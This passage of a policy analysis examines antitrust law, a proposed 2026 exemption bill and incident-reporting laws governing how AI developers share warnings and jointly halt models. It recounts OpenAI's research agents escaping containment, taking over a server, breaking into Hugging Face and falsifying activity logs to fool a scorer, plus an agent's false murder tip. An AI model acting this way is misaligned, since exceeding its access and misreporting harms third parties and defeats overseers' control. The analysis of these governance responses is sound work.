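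The delay has little to do with AI. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not support a long renewal without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in November that industry groups were trying to get a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill. If they failed, sharing threat information would not automatically become illegal. According to Just Security, the Act may have changed the legal boundaries only slightly, and its main benefit was certainty. That certainty matters during an incident, when a company's lawyer may have only minutes to decide whether information can be shared.

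### Privacy, confidentiality and foreign law

Companies also have legal duties outside antitrust law. Many have promised customers to keep their data confidential, and the 2015 Act leaves contracts and trade secrets unchanged. A developer whose terms forbid it to disclose a customer's prompts should not assume that the Act overrides them. The simplest remedy is to put an exception for security incidents in the contract beforehand. The same exception would help in confidentiality agreements with testing firms, since a firm that sees the same fault at several developers may otherwise need each one's permission to warn the rest.

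Legal privilege keeps certain communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. Under the 2015 Act, a company does not lose privilege by giving indicators to the federal government, but the Act has no equivalent protection for what it gives a competitor. If a company shows a competitor its lawyer's analysis of an incident, a plaintiff may be able to see it too. Two companies with a common legal interest can sometimes avoid this, preferably by signing an agreement first. In the first few hours, they can share facts such as hostnames and times and leave out legal analysis, such as a lawyer's opinion about who was to blame.

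European privacy law can apply to an account name or an internet address if it relates to an identifiable person. The law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but companies must still send only what the recipient needs. An indicator with four characters of a token is easier to justify than a full transcript.

EU and UK competition law also prohibit agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. They are stricter than American law in one respect, because they prohibit "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. Even receiving a rival's commercial plans can cause legal trouble for a company that doesn't object. Both systems allow some cooperation whose benefits outweigh the harm, and a narrow warning about an attack should rarely be a problem. But the American exemption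 doesn't apply in the UK, where Google DeepMind is based, or in the EU. An international stop would require legal advice in each jurisdiction, which is another reason to get that advice early.

### Whether the law really deters cooperation

The best public evidence that antitrust law holds AI companies back comes from 2026 testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. Meserole testified about distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. American developers say that Chinese companies have used deceptive methods to access their models and distill them on a large scale. Meserole estimated that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped reduce the lead to four to six months.

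Evidence of distillation is spread across many companies. Account details, network addresses and hashed prompts would all help identify it, and companies could compare them much as they compare indicators of a break-in. Yet according to Just Security, Meserole testified that the Forum's members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

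This is quite persuasive, because rivalry can't easily explain the members' silence when all of them lose if a foreign competitor copies their models. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, but it is hard to see why they would let their models be copied to make a point about antitrust.

The same lawyers might not block a warning about a break-in, because a stolen password raises neither of the problems that distillation does. Distillation is an awkward case for the 2015 Act, since a distiller may be a paying customer who reads only the answers it has paid for. Countering distillation could also mean jointly refusing customers or limiting releases, which are among the legally riskiest things competitors can do together.

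Other evidence is less direct. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of cooperation. The article, written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject that members of Congress introduced in July 2026, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that uncertainty about liability was a major reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. That worry extends beyond antitrust, so a new antitrust exemption would not remove it.

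In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Companies have used some of that room. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks and vulnerabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests that the two companies may have limited the tests to models already on the market because they feared that regulators would object to anything more.

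The 2015 Act's two lapses offer a rough test of whether companies need legal protection to share intelligence. If they do, they should have shared much less during the lapses. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that the Act gave companies the legal confidence to share (CNAS 2026). But Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, although he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The lapses were short, and companies probably expected Congress to renew the law, so they may have carried on out of habit. Experienced companies with established channels are also the least likely to stop. AI developers are still setting up their channels, so they are closer to the newcomers Daniel thought the uncertainty might deter.

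There is no public sign that antitrust law delayed anyone in July 2026. The long delays came from not knowing what had happened. Hugging Face was also more a victim and a supplier than a direct rival, so a warning from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google would have raised harder antitrust questions. Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. If so, even a legal warning could be held up over a weekend while it waits for approval.

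## Proposed antitrust exemptions and the case against them

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. The bill was not a reaction to the intrusion, since Representative Bob Latta, one of the sponsors, had already proposed much the same exemption in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) suggests that the sponsors were thinking mainly about Chinese companies copying American models. But unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, the bill also explicitly protects competitors who agree to stop.

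### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks. Each concerns something AI could do, so companies could act before any harm occurred. The examples in the table do not come from the bill.

| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Intruders working for one of these governments copy a model's weights |
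| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak gets a model to give detailed help with a biological weapon |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control, with a significant effect likely on security, public health or safety | A runaway agent disables the controls of a water plant |
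| AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down | Agents take over the server that is supposed to isolate them |
| AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of any of the above | An agent secretly starts training a more capable version of itself |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | Someone plants a backdoor in a model that several companies use |

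Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend one another staff, software, hardware and data. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI, but only after sending written notice to the head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The bill's exemption for sharing information and assistance rules out price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act has a similar list but adds exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans, which the bill doesn't mention. The invented developer Northlake could therefore ask a rival "Are you going to stop?" with less legal risk under the bill than today.

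A company that receives information must use it for security and must already have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A developer could meet this condition by letting its incident team, but not its product team, read a rival's transcripts. It would need to set up those controls before an incident, since the bill has no grace period for a company under attack.

If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. This is weaker protection than the 2015 Act's liability shield, because a company relying on the bill might have to hand over its emails and defend its decisions for months before it won. The bill deals only with antitrust, so a customer who lost money during a joint stop could still sue for breach of contract.

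The Attorney General could ask a court to end the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case. The court could also end it if the Attorney General showed that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. A joint shutdown of hosted models might increase those risks if it left a victim like Hugging Face without a model to read its logs. An overnight shutdown would probably end before a court ruled, so court review is mainly a check on longer shutdowns.

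The bill has no expiry date, which is an advantage over a law that Congress has let lapse twice. But it is not close to passing. The House version's last listed action is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows the Senate version in that chamber's Judiciary Committee, and neither version appears to have moved since. The bill has support in both parties, with five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors in the House, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

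The annual defence bill offered a quicker route. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether any version will be in the final law. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again and compete for attention with the much broader bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of these is Senator Adam Schiff's own proposal to require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

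### How it would apply to three incidents

Suppose first that **Northlake's agents break into a rival developer's servers**. The 2015 Act already covers a warning about stolen credentials and hostnames. The bill would also protect material that is harder to describe as a cyber threat indicator, such as transcripts showing how the agents cooperated or got around their safeguards. This incident fits the fourth risk on the list, reduced ability to contain or shut down AI. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI gave loss of control as a reason to support the bill, and argued that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without legal risk (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

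The proposed exemption fits less well when an agent does something harmful but limited. Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip did not substantially reduce anyone's ability to control the model, and a police tip line is probably not the kind of infrastructure the sponsors meant. Other developers could still benefit from hearing about the incident.

The bill would improve most on current law for **a jailbreak that works on several companies' models**. The 2015 Act may not protect a warning about a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot explain something dangerous. The bill would cover such a warning if the jailbreak substantially helped someone build one of the listed weapons. It would probably not cover warnings about the two low-severity jailbreaks of April 2025 unless someone found a more dangerous use for them.

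The developers would also have to decide how to respond, and their choice would affect whether they must give notice. Sending a rival a working filter is assistance and needs no notice, but agreeing that everyone will switch off web browsing until Monday needs notice because it limits the use of AI. An embargo on publishing the jailbreak doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it restricts what companies say about a model, while the clause on delays concerns the AI itself. This omission is strange because companies that share a flaw often need an embargo.

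The notice to DOJ is the main difficulty in a joint suspension at night. Companies could legally act as soon as they had sent it, because DOJ doesn't have to approve it or reply and there is no waiting period. With a template and a duty lawyer, they could probably send it within half an hour. They would be much slower if they first had to find out who receives such notices at that hour, so DOJ should set up an address for them.

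The bill has no exception for emergencies. If two companies agree by phone at 03:00 to stop but don't send the notice until 03:20, a plaintiff could argue that the whole agreement is unprotected. The companies can avoid this risk by first deciding separately whether to stop. After both have sent the notice, they can agree to stay stopped and set joint conditions for restarting.

The companies may also struggle to describe a "specific" risk before they understand it. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server but not how they were communicating. A notice that agents have escaped containment by an unknown route ought to be specific enough, though the bill doesn't say so. If the companies extend the stop to another model, they should send a second notice, because the first described a narrower restriction.

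Sponsors could fix most of this by letting companies notify DOJ within, say, 24 hours of an emergency stop. They may not have considered it because they had slower decisions in mind. Just Security's two main examples of protected delays are limiting the first release of new models so that Chinese companies can't distil them, and giving the government longer to test models before release. Companies would plan either delay weeks ahead.

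### Whether "exclusive purpose" allows mixed motives

Companies rarely act for only one reason. A developer that stops a dangerous test also avoids lawsuits and bad publicity, and it may welcome a competitor stopping too. If "exclusive" had its ordinary meaning, hardly any joint stop would qualify, but the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes.

Suppose Northlake and a rival discover on Saturday that AI agents can escape through a tool they both use. They switch it off together until Wednesday, when they finish repairing it. During the stop, a sales manager at Northlake writes to a colleague that at least the rival can't launch its new product on Tuesday. The email would look bad in court, but the defence should survive because every day of the stop was necessary for the repair. If the companies had finished the repair on Monday but kept the tool off until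 Wednesday, half of the stop would have had some other purpose, and a court is unlikely to call that insubstantial.

The test would therefore be easier to pass for a narrow stop with a clear end than for a broad, open-ended one, which seems sensible. The companies would need records made at the time, showing why they included each system and what they were waiting for before restarting. They would also have to rely on a definition that no court has interpreted. The 2015 Act is less strict, since it protects sharing for a cybersecurity purpose even if that is not the only purpose. A cautious lawyer would probably approve an exchange of evidence under the bill but hesitate over a joint stop.

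### Agency guidance as an alternative

The bill is one of several proposals. The Just Security article has the same authors as a legislative proposal developed in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors on their text. A Lawfare piece suggests that Congress could instead add safe harbours to existing legal frameworks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how antitrust policy could allow joint safety testing, pooled resources and information sharing.

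Other proposals don't need Congress. When DOJ and the FTC asked for comments on new guidelines for competitors in 2026, a varied group urged them to cover AI security. Just Security lists RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which work on security, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually argues for less regulation. The Law Reform Institute also submitted a comment, though it wants a statute too. In April the Trump administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, and guidance would be an easy way to keep that promise.

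| Proposal | Who could use it | What it would protect | Whom it would restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July 2026 bill | Companies of any size | Sharing, assistance, and joint delays after notice | Federal agencies and private plaintiffs, and states unless their law conflicts with federal law |
| New agency guidance | Any company whose conduct fits the description | Whatever the agencies describe, most likely information sharing | DOJ and the FTC only |
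| Review of a particular plan | The companies that ask | The plan they submitted | The agency that replied |

All three would be open to companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as Hugging Face or a testing firm. But a review would suit large companies best, because a startup is unlikely to pay lawyers to submit a plan for an emergency it may never face.

Guidance might be enough for companies to share warnings and evidence. It could make clear that a researcher may phone a counterpart at another company about a live incident, and what they may discuss. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2024 that in-house lawyers were unlikely to allow much contact of this kind without guidance or a safe harbour.

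Agency guidance would protect a joint stop much less, because customers could still sue for triple damages. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The accusation may be wrong, but the companies have to answer it whatever the agencies think.

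### The dispute over a general slowdown

The lawsuit came during a political debate that had little to do with emergencies. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to deliberately slow development and for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate the slowdown. OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether such a slowdown would be illegal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*).

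The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that the two together would protect today's leaders from almost all competitors, because regulations would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and the exemption would let existing ones compete less hard.

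Ferguson also thinks there is a lot of competition to lose. In August he said the market for large language models looked healthy, pointing to new releases nearly every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His vote to keep the old guidelines once made him look like a possible ally, but companies can't count on that after his September remarks.

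The companies had requested a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. In October the administration called this request "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A slowdown by the leading companies alone would instead let competitors catch up, but that doesn't fully answer Ferguson, who was worried about a slowdown combined with rules that newcomers would also have to follow.

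Critics on the left also object. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In October, Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

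The Frontier Model Forum's testimony about distillation is the best reply to the charge that companies exaggerate their legal problems. It shows that the law can obstruct some cooperation, but not that companies need permission to slow the whole industry.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects antitrust experts' answers to a question about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. None accepted safety as a blanket justification for the companies' conduct.

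Their reasons differed. One expert said that industries had often agreed on anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and asked the agencies for guidance and prompt answers to companies' questions. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the Supreme Court had arguably ruled that out in the engineers' case and the agencies have no special knowledge of safety. This expert wanted guidance because officials can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law. A third favored regulating AI in advance. At least one would accept an exemption, because agreements without clear rules could be a slippery slope.

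The point about outdated laws applies to the July bill, whose list of risks reflects the concerns of mid-2026. But the Chamber asked the experts about product releases, not about two companies trying to stop runaway agents within hours, and some might have answered that question differently. The fear of private lawsuits, which guidance can't remove, also matters more when there is no time for a legal review.

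### Objections that also apply to emergencies

The political objections are much weaker against emergency cooperation. Warning a victim doesn't keep anyone out of a market, and suspending a hacking test for a day gives a company little protection from competitors. The part of the bargain that most worried Ferguson was rules on newcomers, and the bill imposes none.

The bill's clause on delays sets no time limit. Three developers could notify DOJ that they were worried about AI improving itself and agree to stop training larger models for a year. They would still have to prove their exclusive purpose if someone sued, and the Attorney General could try to stop them. But the same clause would protect both a one-night suspension and the general slowdown that the administration has rejected. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) calls the bill "narrowly tailored", which is a fair description of its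 provisions on sharing information but overstates how narrow the clause on delays is.

Smaller companies have a more specific reason to worry, because the bill protects agreements to limit the use or development of "artificial intelligence" without saying that it has to belong to the companies making the agreement. The ban on boycotts applies only to the part about information and assistance. Under a literal reading, two cloud providers could notify DOJ that a startup's model was dangerous and agree to stop renting computers to the startup. That might be a good thing if the model really were attacking hospitals. But the providers might also sell competing models, and the startup could go out of business before it had a chance to challenge their motives in court.

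Even a joint shutdown made in good faith could hurt small companies more than large ones. A startup whose product runs on other companies' models may lose all its income while those models are down, and it would have no say in the decision. The bill also would not require large developers to tell smaller ones about a flaw that their models share. Large developers could lawfully warn only each other and leave everyone else exposed, though they can already do that.

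Congress could remedy these problems fairly simply. It could extend the ban on boycotts to agreements on delays, and restrict those agreements to the participants' own systems. It could also write a separate emergency rule letting companies stop at once and notify DOJ within a day. They would lose their protection after a week unless they sent a fuller justification. Companies that wanted to slow AI development for a year would then have to ask for that openly.

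## What governments require and what they can organise

Unlike the July bill, which covers what AI companies may tell one another, reporting laws set out what they must tell a government. California and the European Union already have such laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws give officials information they would otherwise lack, but most of their deadlines are measured in days, and none requires anyone to warn another company.

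### What developers have to report

California's law is SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
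- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller model could do the same damage and its developer would not have to report it, though California encourages developers to do so.

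The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguish Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 55 matters most to frontier developers. Its deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed and Meta declined to sign. Companies can follow the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

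| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Trigger | The four kinds of event above | The same four | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Clock starts when | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns that its model was involved |
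| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Duty to tell other companies | None | None | None |

Both American laws also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. If an agent were about to shut down a hospital's computers but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer might have no duty to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

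### How the rules apply to the July intrusion

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agency later said that SB 53 was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

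Snow's reading is easy to defend for most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is less clear. The agents falsified parts of their activity logs during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests doesn't apply. But the state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which may be hard because the agents were apparently trying to fool an automatic scorer.

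State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed it but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, even though the intrusion fell below the threshold.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But OpenAI only linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, so a notice that its agents were responsible could not have helped to contain it.

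When the reporting period starts matters as much as how many days it lasts. The table shows when OpenAI's report would have been due under each set of rules, if those rules had been in force and had covered the incident.

| Deadline | If the clock started on 5 July, when OpenAI found agents in control of its server | If it started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected them with Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
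| New York, 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from the later start, they all fall after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If they are counted from the earlier one, New York and the EU would have received a report before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. But on 5 July the only known victim was OpenAI, and none of the three clearly requires a company to report that its own agents have taken over its own server.

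Signatories to the EU code agree to look for serious incidents in outside sources such as media reports, police reports and social media. That commitment could have helped even without a deadline. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. If someone at OpenAI had been responsible for checking such disclosures against its own logs, the company might have found the connection sooner.

### Why a report may not warn other companies

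SB 53, as codified on Counsel Stack, lets California officials share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention companies as recipients. The report is also exempt from public records requests, so a rival company couldn't get it that way. New York's office may send reports to other governmental bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Both states will publish anonymised incident summaries every year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

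Keeping reports confidential helps prevent others from exploiting any flaws they describe. But a developer could fully meet its legal duty, and a rival with the same flaw might still not hear about it for a year. The EU has a similar gap. Its rules, GovAI notes, don't require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

A company can partly get around this in Europe. The code's initial report includes any action the company recommends to the authorities, so a developer could use the report to ask the AI Office to warn particular companies. Phoning those companies directly would still be faster, and none of these laws forbids it.

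In California and New York, members of the public may use the same reporting system as developers, so a company attacked by an unknown agent presumably can too. But officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so they might not have to read a report from a victim like Hugging Face, which in July needed its report read quickly more than any other company did.

No current law requires a company to report incidents simply because it belongs to an exchange, though the Frontier Model Forum fears such a rule. But receiving a warning can start the countdown to a company's reporting deadline. Under New York's rule, if Hugging Face told a developer that one of the developer's models had caused a critical safety incident, the message might give the developer a "reasonable belief" that the incident had occurred, and so 72 hours to report it. A warning can also be evidence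 against its sender. If a developer told its rivals about an incident on Saturday and the state on Thursday, the Saturday message would show that the report was late.

The best answer to the Forum is that developers must report an incident when they know their model has hurt someone, whether or not they tell their rivals, so keeping quiet would only hide the evidence. A rival that hears about the incident doesn't have to report it, because each developer's duty covers its own models. The EU code also doesn't require a root-cause analysis in the initial report and lets companies state what they don't yet know, which answers another of the Forum's objections.

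Companies will still worry about how officials use the information they receive. The European Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Lawmakers could extend this protection to warnings between companies, for example by barring officials from using a company's prompt warning to others as evidence that its official report was late.

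### What an authority could do within hours

An agency that wanted to help during an incident would first need someone to answer the phone, and California may already have this. A California State Senate (2023) paper on wildfire oversight describes the State Warning Center, which has staff at all hours to alert every level of government to emergencies. The center is part of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports. The center's staff know whom to call about a wildfire, and the state could fairly cheaply give them a list of whom to call about an AI incident.

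The agency could then check the facts with other companies. If Hugging Face had reported the hostname of OpenAI's package server, an official could have asked OpenAI whether it recognised the hostname. From January, every large developer operating in New York must give the state a first, second and third contact for official inquiries. None of the three sets of rules comes closer to creating an emergency phone list, but the contacts don't have to be available at night and the law doesn't give other companies access to the list.

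Officials could also bring rival companies together on a call, much as regulators join the call that stock exchanges hold before a trading halt. Their presence would make the call more orderly and probably more candid, but it wouldn't by itself protect the companies from antitrust claims. That protection would require something like a government-sponsored agreement, set up well in advance.

An agency's warning can omit the name of the company that supplied the information, which might persuade a nervous lawyer at that company to approve sharing it. Omitting the name works well for a stolen password or a description of an attack, but badly for a hostname that contains the company's name. The agency could instead ask each developer privately whether it had seen the hostname, though the developers might guess whose it was.

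The most drastic option is to order a company to act. The table shows which bodies could do these things.

| Body | Staff at all hours | What it could do quickly | Power to make an AI company act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes, at the State Warning Center | Take a call and alert other agencies | None under SB 53 |
| New York's new office | Not required by the RAISE Act | Call a developer's named contacts | No emergency power to stop a model |
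| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Yes | Warn companies and share indicators | None over most private companies; it can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product |
| FBI | Yes | Investigate and notify victims | Needs a court's authority |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Advise a victim and warn others | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Help to test a model | None; it works with companies by agreement |
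| EU AI Office | Unclear | Receive reports and question developers | The Commission can require a company to restrict or recall a model |
| EU countries' cyber response teams | Yes, under EU law | Take a call and warn their counterparts abroad | Varies by country |

Most of the bodies that can be reached at night can't give orders. The European Commission has the clearest power to withdraw a model, but it is not known to have staff on duty at night. That power was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, about three weeks after the intrusion ended. It applies to models on the European market, whereas the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was an internal research model. The Commission would also have to follow a formal procedure, which is unlikely to be finished within hours.

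American courts can authorise forceful action, though not always quickly. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. That was more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers were using. In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but they did not use that power even during the covid-19 pandemic. They are very unlikely to use it to stop a test at an AI company.

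Lawmakers have considered stronger powers over AI and dropped them. Wiener's vetoed bill would have required developers to maintain a kill switch. New York's original RAISE Act banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed the ban in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's office can still write rules, including ones that require additional reports, and could use that authority to ask for contacts who answer at night.

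A government's power to give orders may matter less than it seems. In July, OpenAI was willing to stop its agents once it understood what they had done, but it still needed nine days to find every copy of the models. An order on 20 July would not have made the search any faster. Orders would matter more if a developer disputed the evidence or refused to give up the income from a public product.

### Proposals for faster notice and better reports

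*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed that developers notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at most. Both sides would have designated contacts, and the agency would monitor a phone line or mailbox at all hours. Where necessary, the agency would coordinate containment by companies and other parts of government. Afterwards it could investigate and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

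Under the proposal, before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain dangers. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. This definition is useful because staff could identify an incident by checking whether the company had claimed it could not happen, without having to guess how many people might be hurt. A developer could limit what counts as an incident by claiming very little, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release.

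Other dangerous industries work to similar deadlines. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Airlines must report accidents "immediately and by the most expeditious means available", and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. These regulators also receive reports of events that hurt nobody. In 2024 a nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

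The 24-hour rule could have made a difference in July. OpenAI opened its security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, so notice would have been due by 19:50 on 6 July, before the company resumed its tests on 7 July. An official who asked how the agents had been communicating might have alerted the leaders of the response to the message board. However, Ortega's proposal covers only publicly available models, so it would have to include internal models to have this effect.

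Even a day is nearly twice the 13 hours that the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. The nuclear industry's one-hour notice would be a better model when an agent is still inside someone else's systems. A company can report what has happened within an hour, even though it will seldom be able to explain it by then.

Government-coordinated containment has worked in other fields, but Ortega's examples show that its speed varies widely. Aviation officials closed American airspace within about an hour of the first attack on 11 September 2001, whereas the governor of Pennsylvania took around 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Officials could close the airspace quickly because air traffic controllers were already talking to the pilots. No agency has that kind of contact with AI developers. An agency would be most useful when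 an incident has spread beyond the developers, for instance by coordinating power companies after an attack on the grid.

GovAI's seven proposals of September 2026 are mainly about learning from incidents. Two would widen the duty to report. One would extend it to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which seems hard to oppose after a summer in which most of the serious incidents came from tests. The other would add near misses. This is more contentious, because the Frontier Model Forum wants near misses to stay in voluntary channels and fears that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. A regulator could reduce that problem by setting a later deadline for near misses, so that they don't distract whoever is on duty from more serious incidents.

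Reliable agent attribution, a way to trace an agent to the company responsible for it, is the most valuable of the seven proposals for a live incident. Hugging Face could have avoided several days of uncertainty if it had known whose agents it was dealing with. Rules on which data developers must preserve would help investigators afterwards. The remaining proposals cover safe harbours, independent investigations, and plans to fix failures and share the lessons across the industry. None of the seven provides for an agency to coordinate the response during an incident, so Ortega's plan and Kara's would complement each other.

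### Incidents that cross borders

Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026. The incident fell outside California's SB 53, and even if a state official had received a report about it, they would have had no set way to reach the site's owner. Hours could easily pass while two governments worked out which of them should contact the owner.

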